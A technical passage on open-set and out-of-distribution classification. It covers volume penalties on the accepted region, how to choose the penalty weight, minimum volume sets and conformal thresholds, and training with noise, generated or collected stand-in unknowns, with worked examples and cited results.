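For some shapes, log V has an exact formula that a program can differentiate. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, look for the smallest set that contains a chosen share of some data points. Their sets hold plausible outputs of a regression rather than accepted inputs, but the geometry is the same. An ellipsoid with centre μ consists of the points y for which

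‖M(y − μ)‖ ≤ 1

and its volume is a constant divided by the determinant of the matrix M. Up to a constant, the log-volume is therefore −log det M, which equals the sum of the logarithms of the ellipsoid's half-axes. *The Polarity Process for the Maximum-Volume Inscribed Ellipsoid Problem* (2026) uses a similar expression, with a factor of one half because its matrix is the square of M.

Left alone, −log det M falls without limit as M grows and the ellipsoid shrinks to a point. Braun and colleagues prevent this with a second term. For k dimensions, their loss is

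−log det Λ + k log q

where Λ is a matrix without a fixed scale and q is the value of ‖Λ(y − μ)‖ that, for example, 95% of the points do not exceed. Doubling Λ lowers the first term by k log 2, but it also doubles q, which raises the second term by k log 2. Uniform shrinking therefore brings no reward. They minimised a version of this loss with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, and report that it worked well in practice despite having no guarantee of finding the smallest set. A classifier could borrow the idea by measuring log V at whatever threshold accepts 95% of the known training inputs.

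Penalising log V doesn't prevent flat regions. A box with a side of 10^−36 in one dimension and 1 in the other 783 has about the same volume as the box with 0.9 on every side, so its log V is also about −83. Yet it accepts inputs across the full range of every pixel but one. If a pixel at the edge is black in all the training images, the classifier can flatten the region in that direction without rejecting any of them. The logarithm encourages this because its slope with respect to a single side is 1 divided by that side, so the penalty pushes hardest on the thinnest side. *Faithiful Embeddings for EL++ Knowledge Bases* (2022) mentions that boxes can cause numerical problems when they become very slim while keeping their volume.

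A separate floor in every direction is the natural remedy. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, use a log-determinant with this property, called the coding rate, to make the features of each class compact while spreading out the features of the whole dataset. For m examples with d features each, stored as the columns of a matrix Z, the coding rate is

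½ log det(I + (d / (m ε²)) Z Zᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, and ε here is the precision to which the features matter. A direction in which the features do not vary contributes log 1 = 0 instead of minus infinity. The formula measures the spread of the training examples' features, not the accepted region, so on its own it does not penalise a classifier for accepting distant inputs. Yu and colleagues also have to fix the scale of the features, or the network could improve their objective by making all the features larger. *Semantic-based Distributed Learning for Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2026) uses the same objective.

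### Choosing a transform

Before training, a developer can calculate the penalty, multiplied by λ2, at volumes of 1, v0, v0/2 and 0. The drops from 1 to v0 and from v0 to v0/2 should each be noticeable compared with the training error. The drop from v0 to 0 should be well below the loss from rejecting every known input.

If v0 is above about 1%, bare V passes this check and is the simplest choice. This includes inputs with only a few features, and images if the reference measure consists of plausible photographs instead of random pixels. For much smaller volumes, the best default is the logarithm with a floor, with ε somewhat below v0 and the penalty computed entirely in logarithms. The root is a fallback for a developer who can't estimate v0. The plain logarithm needs a constraint on coverage, the share of known-class inputs that fall inside the accepted region, and even then a flat enough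 region can make the penalty arbitrarily low.

During training, it helps to plot log V, the training error, the coverage of held-out examples, and the size of the gradient from the volume penalty alone. With a suitable transform, log V falls and then levels out while coverage stays high. The total loss is a poor guide because it keeps improving under the plain logarithm as the classifier collapses.

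| Training curves | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| V drops to nearly zero within a few updates and the penalty's gradient vanishes | The transform is flat at small volumes | Use a logarithm, or lower the floor |
| log V keeps falling while training error rises and coverage approaches zero | The classifier is learning to accept nothing | Raise the floor or lower λ2 |
| log V keeps falling and training error stays low, but held-out coverage drops | The region is shrinking onto the training examples | Raise λ1 or the floor |
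| log V keeps falling while coverage and the acceptance of distant inputs barely change | The region is going flat in a few directions | Add a floor in every direction |
| The loss becomes infinite or "not a number" | Underflow before the logarithm | Compute log V directly |
| The penalty jumps by orders of magnitude between updates | A large constant multiple, or too few accepted samples | Use a logarithm with a floor, or draw more samples |

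## Setting the weight: how much training error to accept

The weight λ2 controls how many genuine examples a classifier rejects to get a smaller accepted region. On the two-pixel grid, the classifier rejected one cat in ten. The candidate regions there were all boxes. The more general meaning of λ2 is easiest to see if the region can take any shape, there is no complexity penalty, and the developer knows the true distribution of known-class inputs, not just a sample from it.

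### The weight as a density threshold

Let f(x) be the density of known-class inputs at x relative to the reference measure. A density of 3 means that known inputs occur near x three times as often as random draws from the reference measure. If the accepted region G has coverage C and volume V, the objective is the missed probability plus the volume penalty:

(1 − C) + λ2 V = 1 − ∫_G (f(x) − λ2) dμ

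where μ is the reference measure. The integral adds up a separate contribution from each point. Accepting a point with a density above λ2 lowers the objective, and accepting one with a density below λ2 raises it. The best region therefore contains exactly the points whose density exceeds λ2, and points with a density of exactly λ2 make no difference.

For example, suppose cats' weights are normally distributed with a mean of 5 kg and a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the scales read from 0 to 50 kg. Relative to a uniform reference measure on that range, the density at 5 kg is 50 × 0.399, or about 19.9.

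| λ2 | Accepted weights | Coverage | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 to 7.45 kg | 98.6% | 0.098 |
| 10 | 3.82 to 6.18 kg | 76.0% | 0.047 |

The larger weight halves the volume, but the classifier rejects 24% of cats instead of 1.4%. If λ2 is above 19.9, the classifier accepts nothing.

With cross-entropy, the total probability a(x) that the classifier gives to the known classes falls gradually as the density f(x) drops below λ2. The best value at each point minimises −f(x) log a(x) + λ2 a(x), which gives a(x) = f(x)/λ2, or 1 where f(x) is above λ2. A classifier that accepts inputs when a(x) is at least one half therefore accepts every point with a density above λ2/2. With λ2 = 1, it would accept 99.3% of the cats.

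A transform g does not change which family the best region comes from. For any given volume, the region with the highest coverage consists of the densest points, so only the density threshold changes. Enlarging the region by a small volume dV adds f dV to the coverage, where f is the density at the edge, and λ2 g′(V) dV to the penalty. At the optimum these are equal, so the threshold is

λ2 g′(V)

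For the logarithm, this is λ2/V. With λ2 = 0.1, the logarithm has an optimum at 2.56 to 7.44 kg, almost the same interval as the untransformed penalty gives with λ2 = 1.

With a concave transform, such as the logarithm or a root, the threshold falls as the region grows, so there can be several local optima. Suppose that common cats make up 95% of cats and evenly fill 1% of the space, while a rare breed makes up the other 5% and evenly fills another 2%, giving it a density of 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. Under the logarithm with λ2 = 0.04, a classifier that accepts only the common cats has a threshold of 4. This is above the rare breed's density, so accepting a few rare cats would not lower the loss. A classifier that accepts both groups has a threshold of 1.3, which is below that density, so it keeps both. Accepting both gives a lower loss, −0.140 compared with −0.134, but gradient descent may not reach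 that solution from the smaller region. This and the risk of collapse under the plain logarithm are both reasons to let the classifier fit its training examples before adding the penalty.

### Fixing the coverage instead

A developer rarely knows the density of the known classes, so they can't easily tell in advance whether λ2 should be 1 or 10. The right value also depends on the limits of the space. If the scales read up to 100 kg, the cats' relative density doubles, and λ2 = 10 gives a coverage of 90% instead of 76%. The logarithm avoids this problem because V also halves, but its weight is no easier to interpret.

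The alternative is to choose a coverage, such as 95%, and look for the smallest region that achieves it, which statisticians call a minimum volume set. For the cats, this region runs from 3.04 to 6.96 kg whichever scales are used, while the corresponding λ2 is 2.9 on the smaller scales and 5.8 on the larger ones. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, prefer a coverage target to a density threshold for this reason.

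The two approaches mostly lead to the same regions. Every density threshold gives a minimum volume set for some coverage, but where the density is flat, a minimum volume set may not match any threshold. If a class fills its region evenly, any part of the region containing 95% of the class is a minimum volume set, but a threshold accepts either the whole class or none of it.

Scott and Nowak also show how closely a finite sample can approach the target. Their rule selects the smallest region in a fixed family that contains at least a share α − φ of the training examples, where α is the target coverage and φ is an allowance for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true coverage of this region is at least α − 2φ, and its volume is no larger than that of the smallest region in the family whose true coverage is at least α. For a family of N regions and n training examples, one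 valid allowance is

φ = √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

With 1,000 regions, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, φ is 0.023, so a target of 95% guarantees a coverage of about 90.4%. A developer who needs the full 95% can require the region to contain 97.3% of the training examples, but the limit on its volume then loosens to the volume of the smallest region with 99.6% coverage.

These guarantees hold for any distribution of the data, but they are little use for neural networks. For an infinite family, φ depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family's regions can separate in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of only 2, yet Scott and Nowak's formula for such families gives φ = 0.27 with 10,000 examples, so a target of 95% guarantees only 40%. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions, which make the guarantees even weaker.

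In practice, the rule can do much better than the guarantee. Scott and Nowak tested it with decision trees on points from a mixture of two normal distributions in the plane. They minimised a weighted sum of volume, missed coverage and complexity, and adjusted the weight by bisection, which repeatedly halves the search range. Ten rounds were enough to hit the target coverage almost exactly whenever the trees could reach it. With 10,000 points and a target of 90%, their best version found a region almost identical to the true minimum volume set. A coverage target still needs a suitable complexity penalty. With one of their penalties, the region included tiny, isolated cells around single data points, which they avoided by making the penalty also depend on each cell's volume.

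The simplest way to set a network's coverage, the share of known examples it accepts, is conformal prediction, which chooses a score threshold using examples kept out of training. If a developer holds out 999 known examples and accepts every input that scores at least as high as the 50th lowest of them, a new known example has a 95% chance of being accepted, provided that it comes from the same distribution and no scores are tied. The 95% is an average over possible held-out sets, and the coverage for any one set typically differs from it by about 0.7 percentage points.

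The conformal guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score can make the accepted region enormous. Recent work therefore also tries to minimise the region's volume, for example by using ellipsoids, as Braun and colleagues do. In theory, restricting the region to simple shapes like these reduces the number of examples needed. For a family of shapes with finite VC dimension, the number needed to get close to the smallest volume grows only polynomially, while methods that estimate the whole density need a number that grows exponentially with the dimension. A volume penalty can shape the region during training, and a conformal threshold can then fix its coverage.

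### Who loses coverage

Whether the developer sets λ2 or a coverage target, the classifier first rejects the inputs with the lowest density. These may be errors or genuine members of a group that is rare, varied, or both. In the example of the two groups of cats, a minimum volume set with 95% coverage accepts all the common cats and none of the rare breed. The classifier may still accept a rare group whose members closely resemble one another, because its few examples occupy little volume.

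The harm falls on members of the sparse group. If a face verification system has only a few photographs of people with facial injuries, and these differ widely, it may refuse those people entry while its overall coverage stays at 95%. In a diagnostic system, patients with unusual symptoms may have to wait for a doctor, though this could be better for them than a confident wrong answer. The developer may notice neither problem, because the average training error barely changes.

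Requiring 95% coverage of each group separately would protect the rare breed. The accepted region would then have to grow from 1% to 2.85% of the space, so the classifier would accept nearly three times as many random inputs. The developer would also need to know which groups exist, and would need enough examples of each to measure its coverage.

With averaged losses, the density threshold stays at λ2 regardless of the number of examples, but more data still gives better evidence about sparse groups. For example, a breed that makes up 0.5% of all cats is missing from 37% of random training sets of 200 cats. With summed losses, the threshold is λ2/n, so it is fifty times lower with 10,000 examples than with 200.

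λ2 works better than a coverage target when some labels are wrong. Suppose that 98% of the images labelled "cat" are genuine and fill 3% of the space, while the other 2% are unrelated pictures spread over half of it. The unrelated pictures have a density of 0.04, so λ2 = 1 excludes them. With a coverage target of 99%, the classifier has to accept half of them, which raises V from 0.03 to about 0.28. A coverage target should therefore be no higher than the share of labels that the developer trusts. Neither approach excludes a dog labelled as a cat if it lies among the other dogs, because the classifier accepts that part of the space anyway.

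### Putting a price on each kind of error

A coverage target limits how many genuine inputs the classifier rejects, but it ignores the harm from accepting unknown ones. Pham and Triantaphyllou (2007), in *The Impact of Overfitting and Overgeneralization on the Classification Accuracy*, include separate costs for false positives, false negatives and unclassified inputs. They minimise

C_FP × FP + C_FN × FN + C_UC × UC

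where FP, FN and UC are the numbers of each outcome. An input is unclassified if it matches neither the positive nor the negative class, or if it matches both.

Their algorithm starts with the regions learned by an ordinary classifier and covers them with spheres. It enlarges the spheres in which the examples are closely packed and breaks up the others. An exhaustive search then finds the settings that give the lowest total cost. They tested the algorithm on points in the plane, with the points inside the outline of Vietnam as the positive class. The table shows some of the results for a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes.

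| Costs of FP, FN, UC | Test points | FP, FN, UC before | Cost before | FP, FN, UC after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 16 | 1, 0, 7 | 13 | 0, 0, 7 | 7 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 16 | 1, 0, 7 | 43 | 1, 1, 4 | 28 |
| 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 44 | 5, 3, 26 | 112.2 | 4, 7, 7 | 59.4 |
| 2, 20, 0 | 28 | 0, 0, 28 | 0 | 0, 0, 21 | 0 |

In the third row, the cost nearly halved because the classifier left 19 fewer points unclassified, although it misclassified 11 instead of 8. In the last row, unclassified points added nothing to the cost, so leaving every point unclassified gave the lowest possible cost.

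These results are weak evidence for the algorithm because the test sets were tiny and Pham and Triantaphyllou chose the settings to minimise the same cost that they reported. They later applied the algorithm to a diabetes dataset and reported that it appeared to do significantly better than existing methods (Pham and Triantaphyllou, 2008).

Costs are still a useful way to think about λ2. Let c_r be the cost of rejecting a known input, c_a the cost of accepting an unknown one, and π the share of inputs in use that are unknown. If U is the share of unknown inputs that the classifier accepts, the expected cost of these two errors is

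(1 − π) c_r (1 − C) + π c_a U

If unknown inputs follow the reference measure, then U = V. Dividing by (1 − π) c_r gives the original objective, with

λ2 = π c_a / ((1 − π) c_r)

For example, if 5% of inputs are unknown and accepting an unknown input is 20 times as bad as rejecting a known one, λ2 is about 1.05. With a transform, the developer has to divide this value by g′(V). For the logarithm, this means multiplying it by the volume the classifier should end up with.

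The formula gives too low a value for λ2 if the unknown inputs lie closer to the known classes than the reference measure implies. For example, if the reference measure is uniform over pixels but the unknown inputs are images of foxes, U may be close to 1 when V is almost zero. Raising λ2 may not help much, for the reasons given in the discussion of pixel space.

### What no choice of weight can guarantee

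A larger training set can't replace the assumption about unknown inputs, because all of its examples come from known classes. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a learner can succeed without that assumption. They gave a fuller account in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). The learner trains only on known inputs and is then tested on a mixture of known and unknown ones. The problem is learnable if, as the training set grows, the learner's expected loss approaches the best that its family of classifiers can achieve, at a rate that holds for every distribution under consideration.

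If every distribution is allowed, the problem is not learnable for any family whose members differ in which inputs they accept, because known and unknown inputs can overlap. For example, some blurred photographs could equally well show a dog or a fox. A classifier trained on dogs should accept these photographs if foxes are rare among the inputs it receives in use and reject them if foxes are common, but a training set of dogs contains no information about how common foxes are.

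Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, the problem remains unlearnable if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and has no upper limit on how many inputs its members can accept. A finite VC dimension is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. It isn't enough here because a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and those gaps might contain either new dogs or foxes.

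The problem can become learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite. With a single known class and no overlap, and under mild conditions on the family of classifiers, it is learnable only if the family includes every possible classifier except perhaps the one that rejects everything. Even a learner that accepts only inputs it has already seen would eventually succeed, because it would see all the inputs that matter. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10^1888 possible digit images, so this helps little in practice.

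A more practical result applies when there are only finitely many possible known distributions, such as a fixed collection of datasets. If the input space is also bounded, the problem is learnable exactly when, for each known distribution, a single classifier is close to the best possible both on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues find this encouraging for images whose content and style differ clearly from those of the known classes, but they do not expect any one algorithm to work everywhere.

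*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition to non-uniform learnability, which in learning theory generally means the number of examples needed can vary from case to case. This turns several negative results into positive ones, but some problems remain unlearnable even without overlap.

The volume penalty has these limits too, because it replaces the unknown distribution with the reference measure. If the reference measure is a poor guess at that distribution, the best λ2 for the objective can still be a bad choice in practice.

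### Choosing λ2 without seeing the unknowns

A developer can nevertheless make a reasonable choice using only known examples and some judgement about costs:

1. Decide how many genuine inputs the classifier may reject, overall and for each important class or group. Keep the coverage target below the share of correct labels.
2. Divide the known examples into a training set, a validation set for comparing weights, and a calibration set for the final threshold. Keep near-duplicates, such as frames from the same video, in the same set.
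3. Estimate a starting value for λ2 from the costs and the likely share of unknown inputs. Try a low and a high estimate of that share, since it is usually a guess.
4. Train with weights around this value, spaced by a factor of about three. For each one, record V and the validation coverage of every group. Then search more finely between the last weight that meets the targets and the first that misses them.
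5. Choose the largest λ2 that meets all the coverage targets. If a much smaller weight gives nearly the same V, choose the smaller one, because the extra pressure is achieving little.
6. Set the final acceptance threshold on the calibration set, then measure V again, because changing the threshold also changes the accepted region.

Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) took a similar approach in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, adjusting the class weights until the error rates met their targets. They warn that this depends on accurate error estimates, which they obtained by cross-validation, holding out each part of the data in turn. A measured coverage of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 held-out examples, but about 6 points with 50 examples from a rare group. Rare groups are therefore the hardest to check, and they are also the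 most likely to lose coverage. Random variation between training runs can be mistaken for an effect of λ2, so runs close to the chosen value are worth repeating.

Choosing λ2 with a validation set of unknown inputs biases it towards the kinds of unknowns in the set, even though the choice looks more objective. If the unknowns are all images of static, a classifier trained with almost any positive λ2 may reject them, so the developer is likely to choose a weight too small to make it reject foxes. If they are all foxes, the developer may choose a very large weight that makes the classifier reject many real dogs, even if foxes hardly ever appear in use.

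The proportions of known and unknown inputs in the validation set also affect the choice of weight. If half the validation inputs are unknown but only 1% of inputs in use are, then by the cost formula, minimising total errors on this set gives a weight 99 times too large. Reweighting the two groups corrects the proportions, but it does not make the unknown inputs more representative. Accuracy on the validation set is also optimistic, because the developer picked the weight that happened to do best on it. A developer who uses some unknown inputs to choose λ2 therefore needs unknown inputs of other kinds for the final test.

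## Training on examples that stand in for the unknown

A developer can apply a volume penalty by adding a class of random noise to the training set. V is the probability that the classifier accepts an input drawn at random from the reference measure. If every such input has the label "unknown", accepting one is a mistake, so V is also the error rate on these inputs:

λ2 V = λ2 × (expected error on random inputs labelled "unknown")

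On the two-pixel grid, the noise class consists of all 256 images. A classifier that accepts the 4×4 block misclassifies 16 of them, so its error rate on the noise class is 16/256, which is the block's volume as a fraction of the grid. Ten of the 256 images are also cat examples in the training set, so they are labelled both "cat" and "unknown". This does no harm, because λ2 sets how much weight the "unknown" label gets.

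A developer using λ2 = 0.5 and batches of 128 labelled examples would add 64 random inputs to each batch. This is the uniform sampling estimate of V described earlier, so it stops having an effect once the classifier rejects all the random inputs.

### What the noise class changes

A noise class is usually trained with cross-entropy, which works better than averaging the soft acceptance a(x). The loss on a noise input is then −log(1 − a(x)), and with T = 1 its slope with respect to the score s is a(x). For the random input with a score of 5, the slope rises from 0.007 with averaging to 0.99 with cross-entropy, so the inputs that the classifier accepts most confidently have the most influence on training.

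Cross-entropy also puts the boundary in the right place. If f(x) is the density of known inputs relative to the noise, the best acceptance at each point is

a(x) = f(x) / (f(x) + λ2)

which is above one half exactly where f(x) exceeds λ2. With λ2 = 1, the classifier accepts cats from 2.55 to 7.45 kg, the same interval as the hard volume penalty gives.

The identity holds when the penalty uses V directly. If the penalty uses the logarithm of V instead, its gradient is λ2/V times the gradient of V, so the weight on the noise class would have to grow as the region shrinks. At V = 0.001, each mistake on noise would count a thousand times as much as at V = 1.

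Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, worked out the formal version thirteen years before Turner's proposal. They draw a known example with probability 1/(1 + ρ) and an input from the reference measure with probability ρ/(1 + ρ). The error rate of a classifier that has to tell the two apart is

(missed share of known inputs + ρV) / (1 + ρ)

Apart from the constant divisor, this is the volume objective with λ2 = ρ and no complexity penalty. They prove that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible error rate if and only if its accepted regions approach the set where the density exceeds ρ. The proof assumes that the density is almost never exactly ρ.

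Because of this result, developers can also compare classifiers without any real unknown inputs, by estimating both terms from held-out known examples and fresh random inputs. Steinwart and colleagues used this method to choose the settings of a support vector machine trained with noise. They tested the machine on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised by twelve features for each hour. It did about as well as a mixture of normal distributions, and much better than a single normal distribution or a support vector machine trained without noise. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the machine trained without noise, which has no reference measure. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) applies the same reduction to neural networks.

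A photograph has thousands of pixel values, far more than twelve features, and uniform noise across them is nearly all static. Steinwart and colleagues also warn that their justification covers only artificial examples drawn from the chosen reference measure, and that other ways of generating them, which most of the losses below use, may work badly.

### The "none of the above" dispute

Turner's first version of the proposal, *Ambiguity Detection*, says a classifier obviously cannot simply learn "unknown" as another class, because the class is not compact and "unknown" describes the state of someone's knowledge rather than a kind of thing. A commenter disagreed, arguing that many training sets already include a "none of the above" label and that a complexity penalty should favour a boundary around the dogs over memorising every negative example. The developer could check this by testing the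 classifier on negative examples unlike those used in training.

Turner replied that an "unknown" class would limit "dog" only in the dimensions that the examples happened to cover. Dog, cat and unknown would all still extend more or less indefinitely, and nothing would make "unknown" the default. The commenter then suggested sampling uniformly from a finite region around the dogs and paying people to label the samples. Enough samples, spread widely enough, would provide negative examples on every side. The commenter admitted that this would not deal with adversarially chosen inputs.

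Turner called that approach more immediately usable than his own, but thought sampling around the dogs required knowing where they were. The commenter also pointed out that classifiers convert images into a much smaller set of features, which gave Turner the idea of measuring volume in a latent space.

The identity settles much of this dispute. If the negative examples come from the reference measure, a "none of the above" class is the volume penalty, and it makes "unknown" the default wherever known inputs are sparse. The samples can come from the whole space, so nobody has to find the dogs first. The samples also don't need to be labelled, because λ2 allows for the few that happen to be dogs. Turner's point about knowledge doesn't matter here, because the classifier only has to learn where known inputs are denser than noise.

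His objection does apply to collected negatives. A thousand photographs of chairs define a reference measure concentrated on chairs, so a classifier that rejects chairs can have almost no volume under that measure while accepting every fox. The examples must therefore be widely spread, as the commenter required, but this is very hard to achieve for images. A volume penalty estimated from random samples has no advantage here. It could have one only if the developer calculated V another way, for instance from the leaves of a decision tree.

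### Noise and its worst-case neighbours

Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise without adding an "unknown" output. Their first method, CEDA, instead asks for equal probabilities for all known classes on noise images, so that a confidence threshold can reject them. It minimises

training error + λ × (average over noise images Z of max_k log p_k(Z))

where p_k is the probability of class k. With ten classes, the last term is smallest when every probability is 0.1.

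Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half were uniformly random. The researchers blurred both kinds slightly to make neighbouring pixels more alike, then stretched the contrast back to the full range. With λ = 1, noise made up half of each batch.

The second method, ACET, searches near each noise image for the image that the network classifies with the highest confidence. The search takes 40 gradient steps and can change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network then trains on the altered image. This roughly amounts to penalising the volume of the accepted region plus a margin of 0.3 around it. Suppose the classifier accepts a strip 0.01 wide in the middle of a single feature's range. A random sample lands in the strip 1% of the time but within 0.3 of it 61% of the time, so the search makes training much more likely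 to find the strip. On inputs with only a few features, however, a margin this large would often also reach the known classes.

The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst case near noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
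| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100, other object classes | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA stopped the classifier from being confident on noise, but the classifier was still highly confident on some inputs very close to that noise. ACET removed most of those cases too. Test error hardly changed, at 8.87% for ordinary training and CEDA and 8.44% for ACET. Neither method made much difference on images of classrooms or unfamiliar objects, as expected from the objection to pixel-space volume. The large improvement on house numbers is harder to explain, but perhaps those images have more in common with blurred noise because they contain smooth areas of colour.

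ACET did not remove high confidence far from the data either. In the experiment with scaled noise images, the median scaling factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Among the scaled images forced back into the valid range, the share with confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only to 50.2% for a network trained on house numbers.

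### Generated samples near the known classes

If most noise is too easy to reject, a program can generate harder examples. In *Open-Category Classification by Adversarial Sample Generation* (2017), Y. Yu and colleagues used such examples to train classifiers to distinguish seen from unseen data. Turner cites the paper and considers their work moderately successful.

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee et al., 2017) argues that the most useful stand-ins for unknown inputs are samples just outside the known classes. In its example, two known classes sit near the middle of a square that runs from −50 to 50 in both directions. A small network trained with 100 stand-ins scattered over the whole square remained overconfident around the known classes. When the 100 stand-ins were scattered over a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was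 confident on the known classes and had low confidence everywhere else in the large square.

Their loss adds a term for stand-in unknowns to the usual cross-entropy:

β × KL(U ‖ p), where KL(U ‖ p) = −log K − (1/K) (log p_1 + … + log p_K)

The KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the uniform distribution U over the K classes. It is zero when all K probabilities are equal.

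Lee and colleagues produce the samples with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks compete. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real training images. Normally, the generator learns to imitate the training images. Here its loss also includes the KL term, so the loss is lowest for images that look fairly real but for which the classifier's predictions are uncertain. Such images should lie at the edge of the known classes. Training updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn.

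The researchers set a threshold that accepted 95% of known images and measured the share of photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, that the classifier rejected. Joint training with the GAN raised this share from 14.0% to 39.1% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 46.3% to 98.9% for one trained on house numbers.

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) dispute the idea that low confidence spreads outwards from the boundary. They cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that one class's score nearly always outgrows the others in the outermost polytopes of a ReLU network. When they repeated the two-class experiment with stand-ins close to the known classes and tested the network on the whole square, it still assigned high confidence to many distant points.

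When Vernekar and colleagues gave the network an explicit "unknown" output, it now rejected the distant test points, apparently because "unknown" came to score highest in the outermost polytopes. This partly answers Turner, since negatives near the known classes did make "unknown" the default here. However, they cannot guarantee this result, and the space had only two dimensions. When they drew the stand-ins from the whole square, both methods worked.

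The GAN was less reliable than the hand-placed samples. Vernekar and colleagues found that it covered only part of the boundary, even in two dimensions and after much tuning. In the original demonstration, the classifier had trained on boundary samples before the generator started, so the classifier could guide the generator to them. This incomplete coverage might explain why Lee and colleagues got worse results with an "unknown" output than with equal probabilities.

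Samples near the boundary define a reference measure that covers only a thin shell around the known classes. A classifier's accepted volume can be zero in that shell even if it accepts everything beyond it. A developer who uses generated samples should therefore mix them with samples drawn from the wider space.

### Collected images and two losses

Real images from outside the known classes are easier to obtain than good generated ones. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) presents two losses for training on such images. Neither loss uses an extra "unknown" class, because that would require the features of all unknowns to lie in one part of the feature space, even if the unknowns had little in common.

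The Entropic Open-Set loss uses ordinary cross-entropy for known examples. For a stand-in unknown and C known classes, it is

−(1/C) (log p_1 + … + log p_C)

This loss equals the KL term of Lee and colleagues plus the constant log C, so the two losses differ mainly in where the examples come from. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a stand-in example the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The loss is 3.08, compared with a minimum of 1.10 when the probabilities are equal. The slope of the loss with respect to each class score is p_c − 1/C, which is 0.65 for the first class and −0.32 for the others. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first score and raises the other two until all three are equal.

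Equal probabilities can still be fragile. The network computes each class score as the dot product of its feature vector F and that class's weight vector. With no constant offsets, the probabilities are equal if F is zero, because every score is then zero. They are also equal if F is long but perpendicular to every class's weight vector.

For example, suppose F has three numbers, and the scores of two classes are the first two. Then F = (0, 0, 50) gives each class a probability of one half. A disturbance of a tenth of the vector's length might change it to (5, 0, 50), which would give the first class a probability of 99.3%. If the vector were (0, 0, 0.5), the same relative disturbance would raise the probability only to 51%.

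The Objectosphere loss therefore also controls the length of F. It adds

λ × max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for a known example
λ × ‖F‖² for a stand-in unknown

With ξ = 10, a known example with a feature length of 8 adds 4λ to the loss, one with a length of 12 adds nothing, and an unknown with a length of 3 adds 9λ. Training shortens the features of unknowns towards zero and lengthens those of known examples to at least ξ. Dhamija and colleagues prove that, without offsets, F = 0 is the only minimum for an unknown. They also try thresholding a "scaled" score, which is the softmax probability multiplied by the feature length.

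"Reducing Network Agnostophobia" first trained a small network to recognise digits, with handwritten letters standing in for unknown inputs. On unknown test images, the average feature length fell from 32 with ordinary training to 1.5 with the Entropic loss and 2.2 with the Objectosphere loss. On known digits, it was 95 with ordinary training, 50 with the Entropic loss and 77 with the Objectosphere loss. The Objectosphere loss therefore left a larger gap between the known and unknown averages than the Entropic loss did.

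A further experiment used a larger network, trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the CIFAR-100 superclasses as stand-ins for unknown inputs. The table gives the share of known test images that each network accepted and classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unknown images.

| Known classes, test unknowns | Ordinary softmax | Extra "unknown" class | Entropic | Objectosphere | Scaled Objectosphere |
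|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% | – |
| Digits, letters in varied fonts | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% | – |
| Digits, CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 43.3% |

The new losses were very effective for digits but much less effective for photographs. Even the best version failed to recognise more than half of the known photographs when the unknowns were other objects. The Entropic loss did slightly worse than ordinary training on house numbers.

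The Objectosphere loss also needs values for λ and ξ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the stand-in classes and checking the result on the other half. The machine learning toolkit Ludwig includes both losses, according to its documentation page *Open Set Recognition*. Its version of the Objectosphere loss limits the length of the vector of class scores instead of the features, with a default minimum of 10 for known examples.

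### Large collections and a few examples

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, draw their stand-ins from large existing datasets, since the internet offers an almost unlimited supply of images that probably do not belong to the known classes. They also train classifiers to give equal probabilities on these images. Vernekar and colleagues report that the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues favour this over an extra "unknown" class, the opposite of the result with boundary samples. The two findings are compatible, because a broad collection may leave fewer distant regions uncovered.

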